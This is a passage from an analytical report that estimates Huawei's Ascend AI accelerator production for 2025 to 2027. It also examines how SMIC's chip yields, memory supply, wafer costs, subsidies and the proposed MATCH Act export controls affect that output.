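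The department could also have learned of only part of Huawei's sales plan. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had told customers earlier in 2025 that it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year. It was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. The total, about 300,000, matches the bottom of the range from McGuire's sources. The top of that range, 400,000, equals the planned total that the Financial Times reported for both models. The low figures for 2025 may therefore cover only part of the same plans.

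### Dies mistaken for accelerators

Bloomberg's figure for 2026 is 1.6 million dies and Epoch AI's is 1.5 million accelerators, so the two can't be compared directly. According to Bloomberg's sources, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a new accelerator with four. That comes to 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators contain 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's figure, although most of them are the smaller dies of the 950.

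The exact match also suggests that the plan counted only dies that would end up in working accelerators, since it leaves no room for packaging losses. Bloomberg's sources said the totals included internal yield estimates and dies Huawei already had in inventory, so the totals can't be used to measure SMIC's production.

The same arithmetic narrows the disagreement about 2025. At two dies each, 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of the up to 1 million dies available. If the other 400,000 went into 910Bs, which need only one each, Huawei made up to 700,000 accelerators in total. This agrees with Mizuho's forecast and is not far below Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000.

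The estimates still differ on the mix of models. Patel and colleagues counted 653,000 910Cs, more than twice Bloomberg's figure, and their total for the year required about 1.46 million dies in finished accelerators. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei had struggled to deliver the 910C for much of 2025 but had meaningfully improved output over the summer. A plan from early in the year could have been too low by December, though doubling it in a few months would have been difficult.

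### Capacity mistaken for output

The US officials' estimate of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 was also an estimate of how many Huawei could make, according to the House Select Committee on China. Tom's Hardware reports that the officials thought Huawei "would be capable" of producing that many, and contrasts this with Bloomberg's earlier figure of 600,000.

The estimate is believable for logic dies alone. SMIC could make enough dies for about 2.2 million 910Cs a year by running 20,000 wafers a month at a 30% yield. But 3 million finished 910Cs would need 24 million stacks of HBM, even without packaging losses. China had obtained about 13 million foreign stacks in total, and Huawei had already used most of its share.

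Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies SMIC could supply, but at most 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Treating the first number as a production forecast would overstate output about seventeenfold.

### Production and shipments

An accelerator that Huawei finishes in December may not reach a customer until the following year, so annual production and shipments can differ. The difference is small when output is steady, but not when it is rising quickly. For example, if Huawei's monthly output climbed evenly from 75,000 to 175,000 during 2026, it would make 1.5 million accelerators that year. If each took two months to reach its customer, Huawei would ship only about 1.3 million, because more accelerators would be awaiting delivery at the end of the year than at the start.

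News reports often treat production and shipments as interchangeable. Tom's Hardware describes 750,000 950PRs as Huawei's production target for 2026, while the trade publication Capacity gives the same number as a shipment target. Both figures probably come from the same leak. Sources may also differ on whether they count accelerators that Huawei installs in its own data centres as shipped.

### The likely total for 2025

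Huawei most likely finished 700,000 to 800,000 accelerators in 2025, including those with TSMC-made dies. The estimates from Epoch AI and from Patel and colleagues are at the top of this range, and Mizuho's forecast and the total implied by Bloomberg's die count are at the bottom. Epoch AI's estimate may not be independent of the one by Patel and colleagues, because its model uses memory data from SemiAnalysis.

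McGuire calls 800,000 accelerators a very aggressive assumption for 2025, double the highest public estimates. However, Patel and colleagues had published their estimate of 805,000 three months earlier, and Mizuho's forecast was even older. McGuire's high scenario for that year is better read as a central estimate, although it assumes that all 800,000 were 910Cs, when some were certainly the less powerful 910B.

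### Why the forecast for 2026 rose from 300,000 to 1.5 million

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall by more than 60% in 2026, but Epoch AI later estimated that it would nearly double. The two forecasts hardly differ on how many accelerators Chinese HBM could support. Nearly all the increase comes from memory that Patel and colleagues had left out or expected to be gone.

| Memory supply | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI | Change |
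|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 300,000 | 240,000 | −60,000 |
| Memory other than HBM | 0 | 750,000 | +750,000 |
| Foreign HBM left from the 2024 stockpile | 0 | 280,000 | +280,000 |
| Stockpile saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 0 | 150,000 | +150,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 0 | 80,000 | +80,000 |
| Total accelerators | 300,000 | 1,500,000 | +1,200,000 |

The estimates in the first row are further apart in computing power than in number of chips, because Patel and colleagues' figure is for 910Cs and Epoch AI's is for 950DTs, which are slower. Epoch AI expects only half as much computing power from Chinese HBM as Patel and colleagues did.

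Memory other than HBM accounts for more than 60% of the increase. Patel and colleagues thought such memory was too slow for the most demanding work, but they published their report on 8 September 2025, ten days before Huawei announced the 950PR. They may have been right about its limits and still underestimated how many accelerators Huawei would build with it.

The leftover stockpile is larger in Epoch AI's model because the model counts fewer accelerators made before 2026. Smuggling is the least certain part. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the known route, through the Samsung distributors CoAsia and Faraday, had closed after they exposed it, and that the companies' revenues had returned to normal. They allowed that other routes might exist. Epoch AI infers smuggling in both 2025 and 2026 from the same distributors' revenue. It converts the excess revenue into memory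 at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of that memory to Huawei.

Epoch AI's estimate is very sensitive to the assumed price of memory. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory for the 80,000 accelerators attributed to smuggled HBM in 2026 corresponds to roughly $150–180 million of excess revenue. If smugglers charged three times as much, the same revenue would correspond to enough memory for only about 27,000 accelerators. The estimate may be too high, because Reuters reported inflated unofficial prices. Any smuggling that bypasses these two distributors would raise the true figure.

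### How firm the 1.5 million is

Epoch AI notes that its estimate of 1.5 million closely matches the Wall Street Journal's report of what Huawei expects to ship. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch AI modelled HBM supply for only half of its estimate. The other half, 750,000 950PRs, comes from Tom's Hardware's report of Huawei's plans. If the Wall Street Journal's figure includes the same target, that partly explains why the totals agree.

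Huawei may miss the target. Tom's Hardware reported that full-scale shipments of the 950PR would start only in the second half of 2026, leaving little time to make up for delays. The figure of 240,000 for the 950DT also looks optimistic because CXMT's HBM yields are low.

Huawei would make about 835,000 accelerators in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, if it produced 500,000 950PRs, 215,000 910Cs from leftover memory, and only half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected from Chinese HBM, with no help from smuggling. A reasonable range for 2026 is therefore about 0.8 to 1.5 million, though reaching the top would require most of Huawei's plans to succeed.

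Expected revenue is another rough check on the number of accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would average $8,000 each for 1.5 million accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, so its 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other accelerators. That seems low, since Morgan Stanley put the price of the older 910B at RMB50,000, or about $7,000. Huawei may be selling fewer than 1.5 million, charging less than Epoch AI assumes, or keeping many for its own cloud. The revenue forecast also predates the summer's price increases.

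On 2 October 2026, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend accelerators now outsell Nvidia's in China, although Huawei admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. The claim is believable but is little help in estimating Huawei's output. By one estimate in the Gulf News story, Nvidia sold a million H20 accelerators to China in 2024, about twice Huawei's total that year. Tom's Hardware has since reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero, so Huawei could lead that market with far fewer than 1.5 million accelerators.

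### Forecasts for 2027

McGuire's scenarios of 2 million and 4 million accelerators are based on continued growth from 2026, and McGuire does not model the supply of any component. SMIC could probably make enough dies for 2 million accelerators. At a 20% die yield and a 75% packaging yield, 2 million Ascend 950s would take about 15,500 wafers a month, and 4 million would take about 31,000.

Memory is harder to find. Under Epoch AI's assumption of a five-month delay, the HBM wafers that reach accelerators in 2027 are those that CXMT starts between August 2026 and July 2027. If capacity grows evenly between the year-end levels in Epoch AI's model, CXMT will start about three and a half times as many wafers in that period as in the previous twelve months. If yields don't change and Huawei gets the slightly smaller share that Epoch AI assumes, these wafers would supply enough memory for about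 800,000 96 GB 950DTs. To reach 2 million, Huawei would need much better HBM yields, or would have to use slower, smuggled or leftover memory in the other 1.2 million accelerators.

McGuire's scenarios also assume that Huawei makes only 950s in 2027, but Huawei now plans to launch both 960 models that year (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT has more memory, so the HBM for 800,000 950DTs would be enough for only about 270,000 960DTs, though each should have about twice the computing power of a 950DT. A lower chip count in 2027 would therefore not necessarily mean that production had gone badly.

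### Conversion to H100-equivalents

To compare accelerators, Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion and the H100 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C does not support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit operations instead, and a 910C counts as about 0.81 of an H100. A 910B has half as many logic dies as a 910C and counts as roughly 0.4.

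The next table applies these values to the main estimates. It treats all 2024 accelerators as 910Bs and uses the mix of models inferred above for Bloomberg's 2025 figure. It gives a range for Bloomberg's 2026 plan because the new four-die accelerator could perform like a 950DT or like two 910Cs.

| Year | Estimate | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 0.2 million |
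| 2025 | Kessler | 200,000 at most | 0.08–0.16 million at most |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | Up to 700,000 | 0.4 million |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 0.6 million |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 0.20–0.24 million |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | 700,000 | 0.54–0.65 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 0.88 million |
| 2026 | McGuire, median and high | 1 million and 2 million | 0.66 and 1.3 million |
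| 2027 | McGuire, median and high | 2 million and 4 million | 1 and 2 million |

If Patel and colleagues are right about 2025 and Epoch AI is right about 2026, the number of accelerators Huawei makes will rise by 86%, but their total computing power will rise by only about 50%, because most of the new accelerators are 950s, which are less powerful than 910Cs. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 make up 29% of that year's accelerators and nearly 40% of their computing power. The 910Cs depend on foreign HBM, so when that memory runs out, Huawei will lose a larger share of its computing power than of its accelerators.

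### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 3.8% of that, or 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. Nvidia makes about four times as many accelerators as Huawei, and each has on average between six and seven times the computing power.

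The gap remains large under the other forecasts. The weaker outcome of 835,000 accelerators would give Huawei about 2% of Nvidia's computing power. McGuire's high scenario gives Huawei 50% more computing power than Epoch AI's estimate does, but McGuire also expects more from Nvidia, so Huawei's share is similar, at about 4%. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites estimates that the performance-adjusted output of all American companies would be at least 20 times that of Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times in 2026. Epoch AI's 2026 ratio of about 26 to one, which covers only Nvidia and Huawei, is probably lower partly because forecasts made in 2025 left out most of the 950PRs.

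These comparisons use advertised performance, which favors Huawei. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with about 80% according to advertised specifications. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software wastes more of its hardware's capacity than Nvidia's does.

Huawei's output is closer to Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can generate answers. Counting only accelerators with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.4% of Nvidia's by bandwidth and about 0.5% by computing power.

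A higher yield at SMIC would not change the comparison with Nvidia much. Even if it let Huawei make twice as many 950PRs as planned, and Huawei found memory and buyers for all of them, the extra 750,000 would add only about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would rise from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 5.5%.

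## What low yield does to the cost of an Ascend accelerator

SMIC spends about the same on a wafer whether 20% or 60% of its dies work, so each working die costs about three times as much at the lower yield. But at any plausible wafer price, the cost of the logic dies is only a small part of an Ascend accelerator's selling price. Low yield hurts Huawei mainly by using up wafers that could have produced more accelerators or phone processors.

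### From wafer price to accelerator cost

If a wafer costs C, the logic silicon in one working accelerator costs

cost = C × k / (n × Y × P)

As before, n is the number of dies on a wafer, Y the die yield, k the number of logic dies in each accelerator and P the packaging yield. The table uses an illustrative wafer price of $10,000, 80 dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 75%. The last column compares the result with the 910C's selling price, which Morgan Stanley put at RMB110,000, or about $15,400.

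| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die | Logic silicon per working 910C | Share of selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | $625 | $1,670 | 11% |
| 30% | 24 | $420 | $1,110 | 7% |
| 40% | 32 | $310 | $830 | 5% |
| 60% | 48 | $210 | $560 | 4% |

The savings shrink as yield improves. Going from 20% to 30% saves $560 per accelerator, while going from 50% to 60% saves only $110.

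The Ascend 950's smaller dies reduce the effect of a poor manufacturing process on its cost. At the same wafer price and a 20% yield, its logic silicon costs about $930. Even at 7%, the lowest yield estimated for N+3, it costs about $2,700.

### What SMIC charges for a wafer

No firm price for an SMIC 7nm-class wafer seems to be public. The best-known evidence is the Financial Times report of February 2024, which, according to Asia Times, put SMIC's prices for 5nm and 7nm products 40–50% above TSMC's. TSMC doesn't publish its prices either, but if it charged $10,000 a wafer, SMIC would charge $14,000–15,000, and the logic silicon in a 910C would cost up to $2,500 at a 20% yield.

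The same report put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's. If the 40–50% premium is per wafer, each good SMIC die costs more than four times as much as one from TSMC. That could explain why chip engineers told Asia Times that making 5nm chips with DUV could cost several times as much as with EUV. But if "products" meant working chips, the premium already includes the cost of bad dies, and multiplying it by the yield gap would count that cost twice.

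SMIC's accounts offer another check on the price. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports that no customer accounted for 10% or more of the company's $9.33 billion revenue. If that applies to Huawei, it paid SMIC less than $933 million in 2025. Yet Huawei has been shipping about 32 million products with Kirin chips a year, which would take roughly 100,000 wafers at a 70% yield. At $10,000 each, those wafers would cost about $1 billion, which exceeds that $933 million limit before counting any Ascend wafers.

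SMIC may therefore charge Huawei less than $10,000, or many of the Kirin products may contain smaller or older chips. Huawei may also order from SMIC through several companies that count as separate customers, which would not be surprising because both companies are under American sanctions. The disclosure isn't enough to determine the price, but it doesn't support a figure far above $10,000.

N+3 wafers almost certainly cost more than N+2 wafers. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this to more aggressive multi-patterning, but the public part of their report gives no price. A comparable circuit takes up about 18% less area on N+3, so at the same defect density it is cheaper only if an N+3 wafer costs less than about 1.22 times as much as an N+2 wafer.

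### Memory probably costs more than logic

A 910C contains 128 GB of HBM. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumed in its smuggling estimate, this memory costs $1,920, or $2,560 per working accelerator after packaging losses. That is 1.5 times the cost of the logic silicon at a 20% yield and more than twice its cost at a 30% yield. Chinese companies have reportedly paid up to several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. At $45 per gigabyte, three times Epoch AI's assumed price, the memory per working 910C would cost about $7,700.

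Packaging yield affects cost as well as output. A 910C that fails in packaging wastes two good dies and eight stacks of memory, together worth nearly $3,200 if the die yield is 20%. Raising packaging yield from 75% to 90% would save about $700 per working accelerator, more than raising die yield from 20% to 30% would. Epoch AI expects this risk to grow because Huawei's roadmap relies on larger packages, which will waste more silicon and memory when they fail.

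These figures leave out the interposer, testing, circuit boards, software and chip design, so the gap between silicon cost and selling price overstates profit. They still suggest that Huawei could afford a low die yield, because even with a $15,000 wafer and a 20% yield, logic silicon would account for only about 16% of the 910C's price.

### What a better yield is worth

At a 20% die yield, one wafer produces six working 910Cs, which together sell for about $92,000. At 30%, it produces nine. The wafer costs the same, but Huawei has another $46,000 of accelerators to sell. After paying for their memory, that leaves about $38,500, nearly four times the assumed price of the wafer.

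This gain disappears if Huawei has no memory for the extra accelerators. A higher yield would then only let it make the same number from fewer wafers. For the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, a yield of 30% instead of 20% would save about 24,000 wafers, or $240 million. That is about 2% of the $12 billion that Huawei reportedly expects from AI chips this year.

Huawei could instead use those wafers for phone processors or 950PRs. If SMIC had spare capacity for advanced chips, the freed wafers would be worth no more than their price, and low yield would raise Huawei's costs without reducing its output.

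Capacity seems tight. In November 2025, TrendForce cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it to Huawei. SMIC's Zhao Haijun now expects a severe shortage of foundry capacity in 2027, as Ma reported in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). Zhao was speaking about the whole industry, so the rationing report is more direct evidence that capacity is tight for SMIC's advanced processes.

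Morgan Stanley's forecasts also suggest that lost output matters more than the cost of silicon. According to Zafar, the bank cut its estimates of SMIC's AI chip revenue by more than half, partly because of low yields.

| Year | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | RMB146 million | RMB58.5 million | 60% |
| 2026 | RMB212 million | RMB94 million | 56% |
| 2027 | RMB286.5 million | RMB136 million | 53% |

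The published amounts are far too small, but they make sense if read in billions. Revenue of RMB58.5 billion corresponds to exactly 50,000 wafers, assuming 78 dies per wafer, a 30% yield and a price of RMB50,000 per 910B. That averages about 4,200 wafers a month, which fits a gradual increase to the 7,000 a month that the bank forecast.

If this reading is right, the figures must be the sales value of finished accelerators rather than SMIC's revenue, because RMB58.5 billion is about $8.2 billion, nearly 90% of SMIC's total 2025 revenue. Zafar also describes the RMB50,000 as Huawei's cost for a 910B, but at that price SMIC would collect about $165,000 per wafer. The 2025 cut would then mean about $12 billion in lost accelerator sales, while the 50,000 wafers would cost only $500 million at $10,000 each. Some of the cut may reflect fewer wafers, so low yield may not explain all of it.

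### Why low yield favours phone processors

Patel and colleagues thought phone processors made better business sense for Huawei than Ascend accelerators. Yield helps explain why. At the defect density that gives a 20% yield for Ascend dies, about 70% of phone processors work, so a wafer produces about 315 working phone processors or six 910Cs.

After memory costs, the six 910Cs bring in about $77,000. Huawei would earn more from phones if each processor added more than about $245 to its profit. A better process would make AI chips more profitable relative to phones. At a 60% Ascend yield, the same wafer would produce eighteen 910Cs or about 405 phone processors, and each phone processor would have to add about $570 to match the 910Cs.

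Huawei could conceivably make a $245 profit on an expensive phone that it could not otherwise sell, but $570 is much harder to believe. The true thresholds are lower because the calculation leaves out the cost of the 910C's other components and software support. Low yield therefore gives Huawei a commercial reason to use wafers for phone chips, even though a typical 910C sells for many times the price of its silicon.

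### The report that Ascend became profitable

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time as its yield approached 40%. Tsai and Li present the higher yield as the cause in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. The direct saving looks too small to explain the change. At $10,000 a wafer, doubling the yield from 20% to 40% saves about $420 on a 910B, or 6% of its price, and $830 on a 910C, or 5%.

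Silicon savings alone would turn a loss into a profit only if Huawei was already close to breaking even or its wafers were very expensive. For the savings to equal a quarter of the 910B's price, for example, a wafer would have to cost about $42,000.

Higher output is a better explanation, because Huawei has to pay for chip design and software no matter how many accelerators it sells. The table applies the costs above to the newspaper's production figures for 2024 and 2025, and adds a third case in which yield stays at 20%. It assumes that SMIC made all the dies and applies the 75% packaging yield to both models.

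| | 2024 at 20% yield | 2025 plan at 40% yield | 2025 plan at 20% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910Bs | 200,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 910Cs | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wafers needed | 16,700 | 20,800 | 41,700 |
| Sales minus logic and memory costs | $0.98 billion | $2.79 billion | $2.58 billion |

If Huawei's remaining costs were between about $1 billion and $2.8 billion a year, the line would have gone from loss to profit. Cheaper silicon contributes only about $0.2 billion of the $1.8 billion improvement. The rest comes from selling more accelerators, including the more expensive 910C. But if Huawei could not get 41,700 wafers, it needed the better yield to sell that many accelerators, so the newspaper's account could still be right.

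The profit may also have had little to do with SMIC's yield. Huawei had a large stockpile of TSMC-made dies, and accelerators that used them could make money regardless. Huawei might also have reported a profit because it excluded development costs or valued memory at what it had paid before the HBM controls. The claim is therefore plausible but poor evidence that SMIC's yield had reached 40%.

### What SMIC's accounts show

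SMIC's finances have improved while it has made more advanced chips. The annual figures below come from SMIC, and those for the third quarter of 2026 come from 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. SMIC reports volumes in 8-inch equivalents, so the last row shows its average revenue per wafer multiplied by 2.25 to convert it to the 12-inch (300 mm) size used for Ascend.

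| | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.03 billion | $9.33 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Gross margin | 18.0% | 21.0% | 29.9% |
| Depreciation and amortisation, as a share of revenue | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| Average revenue per 12-inch equivalent | $2,100 | $2,040 | $2,270 |

Depreciation, which spreads the price of buildings and machines over their useful lives, is SMIC's largest cost. In the third quarter, depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of the cost of sales. SMIC writes off its machines over five to ten years, whether or not they produce good dies. Making more wafers in the same factory lowers the depreciation per wafer. SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter, up from 93.7% in the second.

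SMIC attributed its profit growth to higher wafer sales, fuller factories and a different mix of products, as 文 reported in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (2026). SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) also credits higher prices, and gives a gross margin of 22.9% for the first half. None of these factors requires a better yield on 7nm chips. Ma reports that Zhao attributed the unexpectedly strong third quarter to chips that support AI systems, such as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. SMIC mostly makes such chips on much older processes. The company expects its gross margin to fall back to 26–28% in the fourth quarter.

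SMIC reports its entire business as one segment, so its accounts have no separate figures for the advanced processes. It divides wafer revenue by use, such as smartphones or computers, but has no category for AI accelerators. Its list of current research projects includes nothing more advanced than 28nm.

Suppose SMIC sold 20,000 advanced wafers a month in the third quarter at $10,000 each. Those wafers would make up about 4% of its volume and nearly a fifth of its revenue. If SMIC lost $1,000 on each, the rest of its business would need a gross margin of 39% to produce the published overall margin of 29.9%. If it earned $4,000 on each, the rest would need only 27.5%. Both are possible for a company that reported a 38% gross margin in 2022.

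Huawei, rather than SMIC, may bear the cost of bad dies. SMIC says, in describing how it records sales, that some customers can get a price reduction or replacements if yield falls below an agreed minimum. If Huawei has agreed to a low minimum, SMIC could earn a healthy margin even on a wafer with few good dies.

SMIC owns 40% of SMSC, the Shanghai subsidiary it set up for 14nm and more advanced production, and publishes SMSC's results only as part of a total for five subsidiaries. Together the five earned $377 million in 2025, of which $303 million, or 80%, belonged to outside shareholders. Outsiders own at most about 60% of any of the five, so some of the subsidiaries must have lost money, with the profits coming mainly from those in which outsiders hold large stakes.

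SMSC is the most likely source of those profits, because outsiders own more of it than of the others. If it had only broken even, the profitable ones among the other four would have had to earn about $1 billion, roughly as much as the whole SMIC group. SMSC therefore probably made a profit in 2025. That doesn't show that Ascend wafers were profitable, because SMSC's results also include other products, grants and tax breaks.

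### How much the state pays

The government funding SMIC recorded rose from $402 million in 2024 to $473 million in 2025, equal to 43% of its operating profit that year. Most grants appear as other income, so they do not explain the rise in gross margin. However, SMIC's accounting rules also allow it to deduct equipment grants from the value of the machines, which lowers depreciation and raises the margin.

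SMIC does not disclose how much of its published grants supports advanced processes. If all of the money went to 20,000 wafers a month, it would come to about $2,000 a wafer, or $330 for each 910C at a 20% die yield. The grants could cover a useful part of the cost of bad dies, but they are small compared with the price of an accelerator.

SMIC also benefits from low taxes. It paid an effective rate of about 8% in 2025, compared with China's standard 25%, largely because of tax holidays and other concessions worth $220 million.

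Cheap capital may be worth more than either. Outside investors, including China's state-backed chip funds, held $13.6 billion of equity in SMIC's subsidiaries at the end of 2025. Their share of that year's profit was only about 2.4% of their average stake, and the five subsidiaries paid them no dividends in 2024 or 2025. If these investors had required a 10% return, SMIC would have had to earn about $940 million more for them, twice the value of its grants. Not all of that difference is a subsidy, because the return is low partly due to new factories that are not yet fully productive.

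The state also supports demand. According to the Wall Street Journal report cited by TrendForce, China had ordered all state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Those customers can't switch to Nvidia if Huawei raises its prices, so Huawei can pass on more of the cost of a low yield. The government can also direct SMIC to act against its commercial interests. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to its rival Hua Hong because the government wants it to. It is therefore risky to assume that a chip is profitable because SMIC is willing to produce it.

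## What could raise SMIC's yields or hold them down

A new chip process usually starts with a low yield, which engineers raise by finding and removing the causes of defective dies. The equipment and experience SMIC has gained since early 2025 should help. But SMIC is also moving to processes that are harder to control, and a U.S. bill nearing passage could restrict maintenance of its scanners.

### How a factory learns

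Inspection machines scan wafers after important steps for particles and misshapen patterns, while metrology tools measure line widths, film thickness and how well the layers line up. At the end, electrical tests show which dies failed. Engineers then look for patterns in the failures. A ring of dead dies near the wafer's edge suggests uneven etching, for example, while a fault at the same spot on every die points to the mask or the layout. They work through the causes one at a time, changing the suspect step, running some wafers with the change and some without, and keeping the change if more dies pass.

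The speed of this cycle strongly affects how fast yields rise. Suppose each round removes a tenth of the remaining defects. It would then take six or seven rounds to halve the defect density, which would raise the yield of the Ascend 910B die from 20% to about 45%. Those rounds would take about 20 months at three months each, or 13 months at two months each. Real factories work on many problems at once, but good inspection tools still save time because they reveal a defect soon after the step that caused it, instead of months later in the electrical test.

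Higher production volume also helps raise yields. CSIS notes that engineers improve their techniques by experimenting and observing the results of production, so a low production rate slows them down. Small improvements are especially hard to detect on few wafers. If dies failed independently, SMIC would need about 41 wafers of 910B dies with a change and 41 without it to distinguish a 22% yield from a 20% yield with reasonable confidence, but only two of each to distinguish 30% from 20%.

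SMIC learns more from a wafer of Kirin phone processors than from a wafer of Ascend chips because a Kirin wafer holds about 450 chips. SMIC could detect the same small drop in defect density by comparing about 18 Kirin wafers made with the change to 18 made without it. Making Kirin processors leaves fewer wafers for Ascend, but it also helps SMIC learn about the defects that both products share.

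### The tools SMIC has collected

To ease SMIC's shortage of inspection and metrology tools, Huawei arranged for it to get equipment from two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from Huawei's own factory in Dongguan, according to CSIS. American suppliers had been able to sell to them because export rules restricted some tools only for certain buyers and uses, not for all of China. SiEn and Pensun told the suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm and denied any affiliation with Huawei. They had too few customers to use everything they bought, and some of the equipment had never run.

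The machines went to SN2, the Shanghai factory that housed SMIC's only 7nm line. They probably helped yield over the rest of 2025. But SMIC can't count on repeating the deal, because it depended on idle tools that other companies had bought under looser rules.

SMIC has also stockpiled tools by exploiting gaps between countries' rules. Patel and colleagues explain that the United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment controls because their governments have their own. Those governments often take about six months to match new American rules, or never do. Chinese factories use the delay to rush through years' worth of orders.

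In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that ASML could still legally sell its NXT:1980 immersion scanners to China, including to certain SMIC facilities. They consider these machines capable of 7nm-class production, and probably of denser processes if someone subsidises the low throughput and yield.

More scanners mainly add capacity, but they can also raise yield slightly. Each scanner distorts its patterns a little differently, so layers line up better when the same machine prints them. A factory can arrange that more easily if it has spare scanners.

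### Suppliers' service and the MATCH Act

A factory still depends on a scanner's maker after buying the machine. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) described how toolmakers train customers to get the most out of their machines. Until October 2022, American suppliers could help Chinese companies plan, install and troubleshoot advanced production lines, and some researched advanced processes for them. They are still allowed to support older lines. Allen sees reason to suspect that some Chinese companies have deceived suppliers into advising on advanced lines too.

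Companies in allied countries face fewer restrictions than American ones. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) complains that allies provide critical tools and servicing that American companies are barred from providing. Ricketts is a Senate sponsor of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a new bill meant to remedy this.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) covers all immersion DUV scanners "regardless of overlay", so it would also block sales of the NXT:1980. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and Washington could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If they missed it, Washington would control their companies' exports itself. The bill would also deny equipment and servicing to factories linked to SMIC, Huawei or Hua Hong, another Chinese contract chipmaker. It defines servicing to include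 repair and calibration, but also training, troubleshooting and "process adjustments", which are much of the daily work of raising yield.

Lawmakers have since softened the bill. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools. Negotiators also replaced the servicing ban with a requirement for American permission, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The effect on SMIC would depend on how Washington handled the requests, since refusing them all would amount to a ban.

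The bill is not yet law. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other China measures to the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to join the defence bill, which Congress must still pass.

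The Netherlands and Japan run their own controls. The Dutch controls have covered some DUV scanners since 2023, but the Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach over foreign companies unacceptable and prefers to decide on licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Germany, France and three other countries backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Faisal writes that the bill would restrict sales and servicing of equipment made by Japan's Tokyo Electron.

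IO+ writes that yields at Chinese factories would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source for the estimate. A decline is plausible, because parts wear out, alignment drifts, and SMIC's multi-patterned layers tolerate errors of only a few nanometres. The timing is less certain, because more than 300 ASML systems operate in China and SMIC may be able to get parts from those that do less demanding work. If the act passed in December 2026 with its original deadline, the allies' 150 days would end in about May 2027. Even if all service stopped then, yields would be affected only from about mid-2028, by IO+'s estimate.

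### Chinese tools as substitutes

Chinese toolmakers have become strong in etching and deposition but remain far behind in lithography, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). They make about five immersion DUV scanners a year, compared with ASML's 130. Their strength in etching and deposition addresses two of the shortages that CSIS described, but not the shortage of inspection and metrology tools, which mattered most for yield.

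Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion scanners by July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), and factories are now testing whether they work in production. The programme is aimed at 28nm chips, which need far less multi-patterning than N+2 or N+3. Success at 28nm would therefore not show that the scanners can align the cut masks of a 7nm-class process accurately enough.

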